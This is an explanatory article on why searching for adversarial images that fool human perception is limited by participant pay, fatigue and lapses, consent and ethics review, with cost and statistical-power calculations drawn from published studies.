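# How cost, fatigue, consent and ethics review limit the search for inputs that fool people

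## What does it take to search for inputs that fool a person?

An adversarial example is an input designed to cause a classifier or a person to make a mistake. A classifier is any system that sorts inputs into categories, such as a neural network that labels photographs. In 2013 two research groups independently found an effective way to make adversarial examples for neural networks, according to the US standards institute, NIST (2025). A faint change to a photograph of an elephant can lead a network to label it, with high confidence, as a clock. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) observe in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* that a person might well dismiss the same change as a harmless flaw in the picture.

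Many researchers have concluded from results like this that people are much harder to fool than machines. In their guide to testing defences, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) called the gap between humans and machines "astonishingly large". How far we can trust that conclusion depends partly on how hard anyone has searched for inputs that fool people, which are much harder to search for than inputs that fool machines.

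### What counts as a mistake, and how small is small

The definition above follows Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), who had to correct two misunderstandings in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* before they could test people. Both would make it impossible to fool a person. Some readers take an adversarial example to be an input on which a machine departs from human judgment, which would make the person's answer right by definition. Others take it to be a change that nobody can see, but a person whose answer changes has perceived something different.

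Elsayed and colleagues required only that the participant make a mistake, so there must be a correct answer independent of the participant's. The question of whether a number is prime has one, and people in a hurry will often get it wrong. The correct label for an altered photograph is harder to define, because the picture may no longer show anything real. As a working rule, the researchers used the label that people gave the original picture, and kept the change small enough that someone with unlimited time would still give that label.

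The perturbation is the change that an attacker adds to the original image. Perturbation size is how far the altered image may differ from the original. Researchers commonly state it as either the largest change to any pixel or the total change over all pixels, which they usually compute as the L2 norm (the square root of the sum of the squared changes). For example, suppose a grey image has four pixels, each with a brightness of 100 on a scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white), and an attacker raises one pixel to 103 and lowers another to 96. The largest change is 4, and the L2 norm is √(3² + 4²) = 5.

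On real photographs, the two measures can give very different values. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels holds 150,528 brightness values, three for each pixel. Raising every value by 1 gives a largest change of 1 and an L2 norm of about 388. Such measures also match human vision poorly. Salamati, Soudjani and Majumdar (2019), in *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples*, point out that two images can be far apart by such a measure and look identical to people, or be close together and look different.

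### Gradients, queries and transfer

An attacker who has a network's architecture and all its numerical parameters can compute a gradient, which shows how much the probability of the correct label would rise or fall if each pixel became slightly brighter. The attacker shifts all the pixels a little in the direction that lowers the probability, computes the gradient again and repeats, cutting back any change that exceeds the allowed size. The forum essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* explains that this is so easy because engineers train the network with the same calculation, except that they adjust the parameters instead of the pixels. Nobody has the equivalent information about a brain, so an attacker can't use this method on a person.

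An attacker who can't see a network's internals can still submit inputs and observe the outputs. A query is one input and the answer the system returns. Some methods use the probability that the network assigns to each label, and estimate the gradient from how these probabilities change as the input changes. Others need only the label, and search along the boundary where it changes. According to NIST, recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries for a successful attack. Salamati and colleagues describe an earlier method that needed several thousand on average.

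The remaining method is to run the search on a surrogate model, which stands in for the real target, and test only the results on the target. An input transfers if it was designed to fool one system and also fools another. Transfer is common between networks, even when their architectures differ, and an image that fools several networks at once is more likely to fool another.

Queries and transfer are both possible against a person. The human counterpart of a query is a trial, in which a participant sees one stimulus and the experimenter records one response. In direct search, the experimenter chooses each new stimulus based on people's answers to earlier ones. This is possible in principle, but a trial is a poor substitute for a query. A participant reports a label and perhaps a rough degree of confidence, not a probability for each of a thousand categories. The experimenter must therefore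 use something close to the label-only methods, which Carlini and colleagues describe as much slower because they make many more queries. People are also inconsistent. Carlini and colleagues noted in 2019 that networks with built-in randomness were the most common kind to defeat gradient-free attacks, and a participant who answers differently on a second viewing presents much the same difficulty.

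Salamati and colleagues put people inside a search loop, but they were trying to fool a neural network rather than the participants. They noted that a search normally runs the network thousands of times, which makes it impractical to ask a person at each step, so they reduced the number of steps. A participant picked the images that looked closest to the original from a small batch of altered ones, and an evolutionary algorithm generated the next batch from those picks. Around ten such questions were enough to find an image that the network mislabelled.

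More often, people see the images only after the search is over. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used an evolutionary algorithm to find pictures on which two networks confidently disagree, in order to see which network people would agree with. Each run could try up to 11,000 images (22 in each of up to 500 rounds), so the main set of 2,688 runs could try up to 29.6 million. Human participants saw the 1,008 pictures that the team kept and gave 10,080 judgments, none of which guided the search. The search could therefore try up to about 2,900 images for every human judgment. Elsayed and colleagues also searched without human feedback when people were the target. They designed images against ten networks, and the images then misled participants who saw them for a fraction of a second.

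### Illusions that nobody computed

People knew about inputs that fool them long before they had computers, mostly because somebody had noticed one. In 1860 the journal editor Johann Christian Poggendorff was looking at figures that a colleague had submitted about a different illusion when he saw that a slanting line, interrupted by a shape in front of it, no longer seemed to line up with itself. The café wall illusion, in which parallel rows of tiles appear to slope, takes its current name from a café in Bristol where a member of a vision laboratory spotted it. *Motion Illusions Generated Using Predictive Neural Networks Also Fool Humans* (Sinapayen and Watanabe, 2021) points out that motion illusions, still images that seem to move, typically come from trial and error. As late as 2018, Elsayed and colleagues wrote that illusions did not come from the kind of optimisation that produces adversarial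 examples, and that they generally look nothing like small perturbations of natural images.

Some researchers have now used neural networks to search for images that fool people. In *The Art of Deception*, Gomez-Villa, Wang and colleagues (2024) steered a diffusion model, a kind of image generator, towards pictures in which physically identical patches appear to differ in colour or brightness, and confirmed the effect with human observers. Sinapayen and Watanabe evolved still patterns in which a network that predicts the next frame of a video predicted movement. In March 2025 they asked 293 people to rate ten images. At least about a third of participants saw some motion in each of six evolved patterns, but none of the patterns came near the strength of the Rotating Snakes, a well-known human-made illusion from 2003. If nobody had drawn the Rotating Snakes, researchers relying on the evolved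 patterns would have greatly underestimated how strongly a still image can appear to move.

### What a failed search shows

Write r* for the size of the smallest perturbation that fools people, and r(N) for the size of the smallest one that a search has found after N trials. Then

r(N) ≥ r*

r(N) is the size of the smallest perturbation that has worked in N trials, so it cannot be lower than r*, the size of the smallest that would work among all possible perturbations. Further trials can lower r(N) but cannot raise it, and the results do not show how far it is above r*. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that r* is 4, and that after 200 trials the smallest perturbation to work has size 12. The experimenter would report 12, three times the true value, without having done anything wrong. Measured robustness is how well people resisted the attacks that researchers tried, and it can exceed how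 well they would resist the best possible attack.

Only perturbations small enough to leave an image's true category unchanged can count towards r*. A large enough change turns any image into any other, as *Ironing Out the Squiggles* notes, so some perturbation will always change people's answers. But if it has turned a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog, a person who answers "dog" is right. A single wrong answer may also be a slip, so an experimenter has to collect several answers to an image before concluding that it fools people. The number of different perturbations in a search is therefore smaller than N, and at ten answers per image it is a tenth of N.

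*Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (2020) likewise states that testing a neural network by attacking it gives only an upper bound on its robustness. NIST describes a history of defences that passed weak tests and then failed against stronger attacks, including 13 that a single study defeated. Carlini and colleagues add that attacks very often fail because of correctable mistakes in applying them. Random testing is weaker still. Carlini and colleagues calculate that a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing a system that fails one time in a billion.

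This makes comparisons between people and networks lopsided. Researchers attack networks with inputs computed on those same networks, but have mostly tested people with inputs computed on something else. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) qualifies its claim that networks are nowhere near as robust as human vision, adding "or at least" that the perturbations that fool networks do not fool people. Experiments with transferred images can test only the second claim, which is much weaker.

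None of this shows that people are fragile, since the inequality also holds if r(N) and r* are equal. One theoretical reason to expect human adversarial examples, which Veerabadran and colleagues attribute to Ford and co-workers, is that any classifier of high-dimensional inputs, human or machine, will have them if it makes some errors on ordinary noise or natural variation. People do make such errors, but their adversarial examples may differ from those of networks, and the argument doesn't guarantee that anyone could find them in a practical number of trials.

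### Three explanations of a weak result

When an attack on people has little or no effect, people may resist it. The search may also have been too weak to find the inputs that would have worked, or the measurement too insensitive to detect the effect.

The images made by Elsayed and colleagues generally did not fool people who had unlimited time to look, and the experiment could not show whether this was because people resisted them or because the search was weak. People with time may be more robust because the brain has feedback connections that the networks lacked. Or they may still be highly vulnerable, and the images failed to transfer to them because they were designed using networks without those connections.

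Veerabadran and colleagues were more concerned with measurement. If participants have to name the animal in a clear photograph of a cat, they will say "cat", and any slight pull towards "dog" won't show in their answers. So they showed participants two altered versions of the same picture side by side and asked which was more like, say, a dog. Because both versions had the same original content, that content could not decide the answer, and a small bias became measurable. The choice of measurement can also inflate an effect. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) found in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* that agreement between people and networks on adversarial images depended on which images and response options the experimenter chose. Agreement dropped to near chance once they controlled for such details.

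One way to separate the explanations is to include a case where the attack should succeed. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) proposes doing this for networks by modifying the defence so that it is certainly vulnerable, running the same attack, and distrusting the attack if it still finds nothing. The motion-illusion survey had a rough human equivalent. The median rating was the maximum for the Rotating Snakes and zero for a control pattern, so the questionnaire could register both strong motion and its absence. People clearly do not resist motion illusions in general, so the search is the most likely reason the evolved patterns were weak. Sinapayen and Watanabe could not tell whether the problem was the network or the formula they used to score its predictions. An experiment on altered photographs without such a benchmark leaves all three explanations open.

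### Four limits on searching people

Weak searches and insensitive measurements are a particular risk with human participants because of four limits that do not apply to a network. Researchers have to pay participants, so each trial costs money. Participants tire, and their answers then become less informative about the stimulus. An ethics board, the committee that must approve research on people, can rule out some stimuli. Participants must also consent, so they know they are in an experiment and can leave at any time. Even the harmless picture-labelling task that Reznik and colleagues ran online involved all four limits. The team paid its participants, planted obvious trials to detect inattention, and needed a committee's approval and each person's informed consent.

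## How much searching can participant payments buy?

Payment is the easiest of the four limits to quantify because researchers usually report what they paid. A single answer costs a few cents, which is cheap for an experiment with a fixed set of images, but direct search may need thousands of answers before it finds anything.

### The price of one answer

Researchers who need many simple judgments often recruit through an online panel, a company that keeps a pool of people willing to do short tasks for pay. Reznik and colleagues used the panel Prolific and paid $12 an hour. A session lasted about 20 minutes, so each participant earned about $4 for 203 trials. Only 168 of those counted towards the results. Another 30 repeated earlier images to check that the participant answered consistently, and five were catch trials, which have obvious answers and are used to detect inattention. Dividing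 $4 by 168 gives 2.4 cents per usable judgment.

Other online studies paid similar rates. In *SCOOTER*, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) asked people to rate how likely an image was to have been altered. An 18-minute session at £9 an hour costs £2.70 and yields 100 usable ratings, or 2.7 pence per rating.

Laboratory work costs more. Harrington and Deza (2022), in *Finding Biological Plausibility for Adversarially Robust Features via Metameric Tasks*, tested how well people could tell synthesised images from originals at the edge of their vision. Participants rested their chins on a support 50 cm from the screen and saw each image for a tenth of a second, which is hard to arrange in someone's home. Twelve students each took part for six hours at $20 an hour, which came to $1,440. By comparison, the 60 participants whose data Reznik and colleagues used earned about $240 in total.

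| Study | Hourly pay | Work per participant | Participants |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reznik and colleagues | $12 | 203 trials in about 20 minutes | 60 |
| Veerabadran and colleagues, online experiments | $8 to $15 | 104 trials | about 100 per condition |
| Fazlija and colleagues | £9 | 106 images in about 18 minutes | 346 |
| Harrington and Deza | $20 | 6 hours over 2 to 6 days | 12 |

According to Prolific's *What is your pricing?*, the panel charges universities and non-profits a fee of 33.3% on top of participants' earnings, and companies 42.857%. CloudResearch's *Changes to Connect Pricing* lists fees of 25% for academic and non-profit research and 40% for everyone else on Connect, a rival panel, from January 2025.

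Panels also set minimum pay. Prolific requires at least $8 an hour and recommends $12, while MobLab's *How Study Costs and Service Fees are Calculated* lists the same minimum and recommends $10. Researchers can't avoid Prolific's minimum by underestimating how long a task takes, because Prolific calculates the hourly rate from the median time participants actually spent.

Amazon Mechanical Turk used to be a potentially cheaper option, where researchers set the price of each task. Its *Pricing* page lists a fee of 20%, with a minimum of one cent per assignment, and another 20% for tasks meant for ten or more people. The service closed permanently on 30 September 2026, according to its *FAQs* (2026).

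Researchers also pay for answers they can't use. In their first experiment, Fazlija and colleagues invited 128 people to obtain 74 usable sets of ratings. Seventeen people failed a colour-vision test, 16 failed a test of whether they had understood the task, and five failed the attention checks. The other 16 withdrew, never started or had technical trouble. Most of those who failed did so at the entry tests, and people who failed a check received reduced pay, so the share of money lost was smaller than the share of participants lost.

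Reznik and colleagues excluded four of their 64 participants. If they paid all 64 and Prolific charged its current academic fee, the study cost about $341, or 3.4 cents per usable judgment. The calculations below use 2.4 cents, which leaves out the fee and the excluded participants, so they understate the cost.

### Pricing one search

The search that Reznik and colleagues ran on neural networks can be used to estimate the cost of a similar search with people. Its optimiser adjusted 130 numbers, which an image generator turned into a picture. A full-length run had 500 rounds, called generations, with 22 candidate pictures in each.

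If a person replaced the networks and gave one answer per candidate, one full-length run would cost 11,000 × $0.0238, or about $262. All 2,688 planned runs would cost about $704,000. These are upper limits before fees, since a run could stop early. Prolific's academic fee would raise the total to about $939,000, and its corporate fee would raise it to just over $1 million. Paying the minimum of $8 an hour would reduce the total before fees to about $469,000.

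Recruiting enough people would also be a problem. The full set of runs would take 176,000 sessions of 20 minutes each, and Prolific's *Get expert human feedback, fast* lists a little over 200,000 active panel members. Reznik and colleagues accepted only US residents aged 18 to 50 with English as their first language and normal colour vision, so the same people would have to take part many times.

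But a single run costs $262, which is well within an academic budget, and finding one image that fools people doesn't take 2,688 runs. A 2026 call for proposals at the University of Amsterdam offered psychologists up to about €1,000 per project to spend on Prolific, with the platform fee already covered. That would pay for about four runs. Four runs would also produce a lot of data by the field's standards, since one full-length run would use more judgments than the 10,080 collected in the whole human study by Reznik and colleagues.

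The weak point in this calculation is that it assumes one answer per candidate. Participants in the human study pressed one of six buttons (two categories, each with three levels of confidence). Because people answer inconsistently, a single press is very weak evidence of how strongly an image biases them towards the wrong category.

### The price of precision

Veerabadran and colleagues measured how small that pull can be. When no pixel differed from the original by more than 2 brightness levels out of 256, participants chose the image that the attack favoured on 52% of trials, where guessing would give 50%. The number of answers needed to tell such a rate from guessing is approximately

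n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / d²

Here d is the distance from 50%, and 0.25 is the variance of an answer that is equally likely to go either way. The value 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5% in a two-sided test, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. For a rate of 52%, d is 0.02 and n is about 4,900. At 2.4 cents per answer, testing one candidate costs about $117.

Larger effects cost far less to detect because the number of answers needed falls with the square of d. Detecting a rate of 55% takes about 780 answers and costs $19, while detecting a rate of 60% takes about 200 and costs less than $5.

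Veerabadran and colleagues could detect such a small effect because they pooled answers across images. The 389 people in that experiment each completed 96 trials besides the catch trials, giving about 37,000 answers across four perturbation sizes, or about 9,300 per size if the sizes were equally common. That is plenty to show that perturbations of a given size have some effect on average. Someone searching for the best image can't pool answers this way, because they need to know which particular image works better than the others. The average also hides differences between images, and the rate for some images may well have been above 52%.

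Showing that an image has no effect costs slightly more. Fazlija and colleagues warn that failing to find a difference between real and altered images does not prove that people can't tell them apart. They recommend an equivalence test, in which the researcher decides beforehand the largest difference that would be too small to matter, then tests whether the true difference lies within that margin. With a margin of two percentage points and the same error rates as above, the test needs about 5,350 answers, or $127, for an image that has no effect.

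### Why ranking is cheaper

An evolutionary search only has to rank candidates well enough that the next generation resembles the better ones more than the worse ones. It can do this without establishing that any candidate differs from chance. Ranking mistakes slow the search, but later generations can make up for them.

If one candidate pulls people towards the wrong answer on 50% of trials and another does so on 60%, the stronger one will come out ahead about two times in three after ten answers each, with ties settled by a coin toss. Establishing the difference with the usual statistical test would take about 385 answers each. The lower accuracy may be good enough for a search that has hundreds of generations to recover from errors.

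The saving shrinks when the candidates are nearly alike. If their true rates are 50% and 52%, collecting ten answers for each puts the higher-rate candidate ahead only about 54% of the time. Getting that back up to two times in three takes about 230 answers for each. The table gives the cost of one run of 11,000 candidates at each level of care.

| Answers per candidate | What they achieve | Cost of one run |
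| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A very noisy hint | $262 |
| 10 | Right order two times in three, for candidates 10 points apart | $2,600 |
| 230 | Right order two times in three, for candidates 2 points apart | $60,000 |
| 4,900 | Reliable detection of a 2-point effect in each candidate | $1.3 million |

Where a search falls in this table depends on how much the attacker may change the image. If large changes are allowed, some candidates will work much better than others and the cheap rows apply. With small perturbations, the result from Veerabadran and colleagues suggests that most candidates will be within a few points of chance, at least at the start, which moves the search towards the expensive rows. Small perturbations also matter most for comparing people with networks.

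A cheap search also needs a final check on new participants, because the candidate with the best score in a noisy test usually looks better than it is. If none of the 22 candidates in a generation has any effect and each gets ten answers, there is still a 71% chance that at least one scores eight or more out of ten. The check is needed only once, on the image that the search finally picks, and it costs about $117 even if that image's effect is as small as two points.

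### Waiting for the next generation

A search on people is slow as well as expensive, because the optimiser can't choose the second generation of candidates until it has the answers for the first. In the study by Reznik and colleagues, a usable answer took about seven seconds, including the session's overheads. At that pace, participants working one after another without a break would need about 22 hours to judge 11,000 candidates. Hiring more people lets the researcher collect several answers per candidate at once and carry out separate runs in parallel, but each generation within a run still has to wait for the one before it.

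The gaps between participants can take up more time than the answering. Prolific tells customers they can start receiving responses within hours. A laboratory that posted each generation as a separate study and completed one a day would need 500 days for a full-length run of 500 generations.

Software can close most of these gaps. *Active Inference with People* (Gautheron, Jacoby and Harrison, 2026) used PsyNet, a package that can recruit participants automatically and choose each new trial based on the answers already collected, including those of earlier participants. PsyNet also includes genetic algorithms that run on human feedback. But a continuous search ties up money, because Prolific sets aside the payment for a study's full sample when the researcher publishes it, and pausing the study doesn't release the money. A researcher who doesn't know how many generations a search will take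 must either reserve enough for the longest case or split the search into smaller studies and wait between them.

### Searches that people can guide

Direct search is affordable when only a few quantities vary. In *Evaluating Deep Human-in-the-Loop Optimization for Retinal Implants Using Sighted Participants*, Schoinas, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) tuned 13 numbers using 60 answers from each person. They aimed to help people see, but the method would also work for finding inputs that fool people.

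A retinal implant stimulates the eye electrically, and the wearer sees blobs of light whose size and shape differ from person to person. The 13 numbers describe those differences. Seventeen sighted students looked at simulations of what a wearer would see. On each trial, a student saw two versions of a digit, produced with different settings, and picked the one that looked more like the digit. A statistical model then updated its estimate of which settings the student preferred. The next trial compared the best settings so far with the settings for which the model's prediction was most uncertain.

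After 60 choices, the researchers compared the tuned system with two untuned ones. In the standard condition, 16 of the 17 students preferred the tuned version. All 17 preferred it when the researchers deliberately gave the system wrong assumptions about how much current the eye needed, and 14 preferred it when the simulated eyes fell outside the range the system was trained on. At about 2.4 cents an answer, 60 choices would cost $1.43.

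With students, the search reduced the pixel-by-pixel error only to 0.27, compared with 0.07 in earlier tests with simulated users. The students' choices matched the simulated user's only about half the time, no better than guessing between two options. Schoinas and colleagues suggest that the students were judging by something other than pixel-by-pixel accuracy. Estimates of the cost of a human search are therefore likely to be too low if they are based on simulated people.

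Researchers can also reduce the number of answers they need by choosing each trial more carefully. In their first experiment, Gautheron and colleagues used a set of 15 trivia questions to measure how much 200 people knew about a subject. After every answer, the program updated its estimates of the person's knowledge and the questions' difficulty. It then selected the question that was expected to reduce uncertainty most, and stopped when no remaining question was expected to be informative enough. Participants answered 9.9 questions on average instead of 15. In a simulation that reused real people's answers to all the questions, the method kept 96% of the information with 37% fewer questions. A random selection of the same number of questions provided less information.

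A saving of 30 to 40% would reduce the $704,000 bill to between about $420,000 and $490,000. That would help, but it wouldn't change what kind of search is possible, and a method for measuring knowledge might not save as much in a search for images.

Their second experiment is closer to an attack, because the program had to find the item with the strongest effect. It looked for the trivia question that best separated people with a college education from people without one, and could ask each participant only five questions. In simulations on real answers, it identified the best question up to three times as often as a design that divided the questions evenly. All the methods did worse with 30 candidate questions than with 15. An image search has vastly more than 30 options, too many to try them all.

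In *MindPilot*, Li, Xie and colleagues (2026) searched for images that would push brain activity, measured by scalp electrodes (EEG), towards a chosen state. They considered live recording too costly and impractical for large-scale searches, so they mostly searched with a surrogate model that predicts the recordings. They also ran short live tests with ten people. In one test, participants rated how happy or sad each image made them feel, and the program used these ratings instead of brain signals to choose and generate the next images. Over ten steps, the average rating rose from 0.45 to 0.60 on a scale from 0 to 1.

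Ten search steps can be enough to shift people's answers when the search can use any picture. Pleasant pictures are common and people can easily tell them from unpleasant ones, so they are much easier to find than a faint perturbation that makes people mistake a cat for a dog.

If a search varies only a few quantities, the best perturbation it can find may be much larger than r*, the smallest that would fool people. If an attacker varies 13 numbers and finds nothing, people may be robust, or the images that would fool them may require changes that those 13 numbers can't produce. Paying for more answers in the same search would not show which explanation is right.

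### When the participant is a program

All these prices assume a person gives the answers. An online researcher usually can't see who is at the keyboard, and AI models can now look at images and fill in forms. Fazlija and colleagues listed automated respondents among the known hazards of online studies. As one defence, they included images with written instructions to choose a particular option, but a model that can read text in images can follow those instructions. They also gave the rating task to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, and it consistently flagged the altered images from four of the six attacks they tested. Prolific runs more than 40 checks on participants' identity and behaviour, and lets researchers reject careless work.

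The share of answers that now come from programs is uncertain, but even a small share can be costly. If programs supply a fraction f of the answers, and those answers are unrelated to the images, the measured effect is multiplied by 1 − f and the number of answers needed is multiplied by 1/(1 − f)². At f = 0.1, detecting a 52% rate takes about 6,050 answers instead of 4,900, which raises the cost per candidate from $117 to $144.

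Programs that do look at the images could do more damage. In the experiment by Veerabadran and colleagues, a neural network that was not used to design the images chose the one favoured by the attack 85.3% of the time, against 52% for people. Suppose that people were unaffected and chose that image 50% of the time, but some answers came from an AI model that behaved like the network. If the model supplied only about one answer in 18, the overall rate would be 52%, and the apparent effect on people would come entirely from the model. This is unlikely to explain the original result, which appeared in August 2023, but it is a risk for anyone who repeats the experiment online today.

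More answers would not remove this kind of bias. A surer remedy is to watch participants do the task in person, as Harrington and Deza could in their laboratory. At their rate of $20 an hour and the same pace of work, each answer would cost about 4 cents, and a full-length run with one answer per candidate would cost about $437 instead of $262.

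## How long can a participant keep giving useful answers?

People who do a dull task for long enough miss things or start thinking about something else, so a participant's thousandth answer can be worth less than the first. The prices above don't account for this, and an answer from someone who isn't looking at the image costs as much as any other. An attacker can also exploit these lapses, as one computer adversary did by placing hard trials late in the task.

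### The vigilance decrement

In 1943 the psychologist Norman Mackworth began studying why British airborne radar operators were missing German submarines. Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025) describe in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* how he imitated the job in a laboratory. Observers watched a pointer move round a blank dial in regular steps and reported the occasional double jump. Their detection rate dropped steeply in the first half hour of a two-hour watch, then more slowly. Mackworth published the first results in 1948. Psychologists call the decline in detection with time on a task the vigilance decrement.

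Performance can decline much sooner. In *Beyond detection rate*, Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) describe a task in which most images in a stream stay on screen for 0.8 seconds, and people respond only to the 10% or so that stay for 1.12 seconds. Detection of these longer images falls within three minutes.

Observers can also recover quickly. Mackworth found that a telephone call, a half-hour break or information about their performance could reduce or remove the decrement, according to Klein and Feltmate (2025) in *The vigilance decrement*. Urging people to be especially attentive had no effect, so telling participants to concentrate probably does little to prevent the decrement.

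### Lower sensitivity or greater reluctance

An observer who reports fewer targets may have become worse at telling targets from everything else, or may simply want more evidence before reporting one. Signal detection theory separates these using the hit rate H (the share of targets that the observer reports) and the false-alarm rate F (the share of non-targets that the observer reports by mistake):

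sensitivity d′ = z(H) − z(F)

criterion c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, with z(0.5) = 0. A higher c means greater reluctance. Suppose an observer starts with 84% hits and 16% false alarms, which gives a d′ of about 2 and a c of 0. Later the hit rate falls to 69%. If false alarms have risen to 31%, d′ has halved to about 1. If they have fallen to 7%, d′ is still about 2 and c has risen to about 0.5.

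When an experimenter tests an attack on people by asking which of two images looks more like a dog, participants have to pick one, so reluctance to report a target can't affect the result, though a loss of sensitivity still could.

Psychologists have disagreed since 1963 about which of the two occurs. That year Broadbent and Gregory attributed the decrement to reluctance, while J. Mackworth (not the Mackworth of the clock test) and Taylor found that sensitivity fell, even in forced-choice tasks. Klein and Feltmate trace the later debate. A review in the 1970s found that losses of sensitivity were uncommon and were about 20% when they occurred. But a 1995 meta-analysis of 138 experimental conditions found that sensitivity fell in the vast majority.

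In 2016 Thomson, Besner and Smilek argued that many of these losses were an artefact. Modern vigilance tasks are often so easy that observers make almost no false alarms. As observers grow more reluctant to report a target, their hit rate falls but their false-alarm rate can't fall any further, so the calculated d′ drops. To test this, they asked people to spot the names of four-legged animals and included the names of other creatures as lures, which attracted more false alarms. When they analysed only the targets and lures, reluctance grew but sensitivity did not fall. Fraulini and colleagues (2017) replied in *A critical examination of research theoretical underpinnings discussed in Thomson et al* that the experiment was unsuitable for measuring either quantity. Klein and Feltmate think Thomson and colleagues ignored much of the literature, but accept that rare false alarms, lapses and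 guessing can all produce a spurious loss.

Newer studies vary signal strength and plot how often people report a target at each level. The curve's steepness reflects sensitivity, its horizontal position reflects the criterion, and its upper and lower limits reflect lapses and guesses. In *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement*, McCarley and Yamani (2021) used this method with 99 young adults. As the task went on, participants became more reluctant to report a target, less sensitive and more prone to lapses. In an online replication, *A hierarchical Bayesian analysis of psychometric curve changes in a vigilance task*, Gyles, Yusuke and McCarley (2021) found only "anecdotal" evidence of lower sensitivity.

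For *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement*, McCarley, Gyles and colleagues (2026) tested 356 people on noisy images at 40 trials a minute, conditions meant to encourage a loss of sensitivity. They found decisive evidence against a loss, and traced an earlier finding of one to a misspecified model. In *Criterion shifts, not declines in sensitivity, characterize the vigilance decrement* (2026), Skinner, Cook and colleagues made participants label every image, so that a failure to respond could not be mistaken for a judgment that no target was present. Participants again grew more reluctant to report a target, but their sensitivity showed no reliable change.

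The recent evidence therefore points mostly to reluctance and lapses. Of these, lapses are the main concern in a forced-choice experiment, but the 1963 forced-choice result is a reason not to rule out a loss of sensitivity.

### Eighteen minutes with and without feedback

Researchers also disagree about why performance declines. One theory is that attention draws on a store that empties with use and refills only with rest. Other researchers think people gradually turn their attention to something else. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026) conclude in their editorial, *Advances in vigilance research*, that no single theory fully accounts for the decline.

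Robison, Flores and Rudd (2026) tested the two ideas in *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement*. If the store is running out, telling people their scores might improve their overall performance, but it shouldn't slow the decline. Participants watched for a 0 among Ds and backward Ds. A character flashed for 0.04 seconds about once a second, and one in six was a 0. After every 90 trials, participants had a 10-second pause, in which one group saw their accuracy for those trials and the other saw only a countdown.

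In the first experiment, 595 students completed 450 trials over nine minutes. Sensitivity fell clearly in students who got no feedback, but ended about where it began in those who did. In the second experiment, 99 students completed 900 trials over 18 minutes. Between the first and last blocks, sensitivity changed by d = −1.09 in the control group and d = −0.40 in the feedback group, where d is the average change divided by the standard deviation of the individual changes. If those changes followed a normal curve, about 86% of the control group got worse, compared with about 66% of the feedback group.

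False alarms rose slightly over the 18 minutes, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that sensitivity doesn't fall. If participants had only become more reluctant to respond, false alarms would have become rarer. However, occasional guesses during lapses of attention could have produced the same pattern, and d′, the measure of sensitivity, can't rule that out on its own.

Feedback also showed no benefit in a third experiment, which used a nearly identical task with 281 students at another university. Sensitivity fell by similar amounts with and without feedback. These students performed better overall, and Robison and colleagues suspected that differences between the samples explained the result.

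Telling participants which altered images had misled them would train them to resist the attack, so the only feedback an experimenter could safely give them is their scores on catch trials.

### What a lapse does to a forced choice

A lapse is a trial that the participant answers without attending to the stimulus, so researchers treat the answer as a guess. With two options, a guess favours the attack half the time. This holds even for someone who always presses the left-hand button, provided the experimenter randomises which option appears on the left. If λ is the share of trials that are lapses, and the true rate is how often attentive people choose the answer that the attack favours, then

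observed rate = 0.5 × λ + (1 − λ) × true rate

With 20% lapses, a true rate of 60% appears as 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 58%. The effect shrinks from 10 points above chance to 8, so, as with random answers from programs, the number of trials needed rises, in this case by a factor of 1/0.8², or about 1.56. By the formula in the previous section, it rises from 196 to about 306.

Lapse rates in short online tasks can be well below 20%. Gyles, Yamani and McCarley fitted a more general version of this formula in *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task*. Participants recruited through Prolific saw four three-digit numbers every 1.5 seconds and judged whether the numbers came from normal or malicious network activity. Over a 12-minute session, the estimated lapse rate rose from 5% in the first four minutes to 7% in the last four. Participants also became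 better at judging the numbers, and their overall hit and false-alarm rates barely changed.

At a lapse rate of 7%, an experimenter needs about 16% more trials than with no lapses. The true lapse rate for online participants may be higher, because the estimate excludes 20 of the 200 people for scoring too low in at least one part of the session.

### Can inattention explain human robustness?

Inattention may make people seem more robust than they are, though Veerabadran and colleagues called it "one minor factor" in the gap between people, who sided with the attack on 52% of trials, and the network, which did so on 85.3%. For a given true rate, the formula gives the amount of inattention that would produce the observed 52%.

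| Lapse rate | True rate behind an observed 52% | Trials needed, relative to no lapses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7% | 52.2% | 1.2 times |
| 20% | 52.5% | 1.6 times |
| 50% | 54% | 4 times |
| 94% | 85.3% | about 310 times |

For attentive people to be as vulnerable as the network, participants would have had to guess on about 94% of trials.

Catch trials make it implausible that participants guessed on 94% of trials. Eight of the 104 trials had an obvious answer, such as whether an unaltered picture of a dog or a picture of a cat is more cat-like. In the experiment that gave the 52% figure, a second wrong answer on these trials ended the session, and the researchers did not analyse that person's data. Someone who guessed on 94% of trials would fail each catch trial 47% of the time, and would have only about a 5% chance of making at most one mistake in eight. Nearly 7,900 such people would have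 had to start the task for 389 to finish it. The researchers recruited roughly 100 people for each of the four conditions.

One weakness of this argument is that catch trials are easy to recognise. A dog beside a cat looks nothing like two almost identical pictures of an omelette, so a participant could answer the catch trials properly and guess on the rest. But the same participants also saw stronger perturbations, and averaged over all four sizes, they favoured the attack by 5 to 7 percentage points more than chance. Someone who guesses on 94% of trials can exceed chance by at most about 3 points, even if every attentive answer favours the attack.

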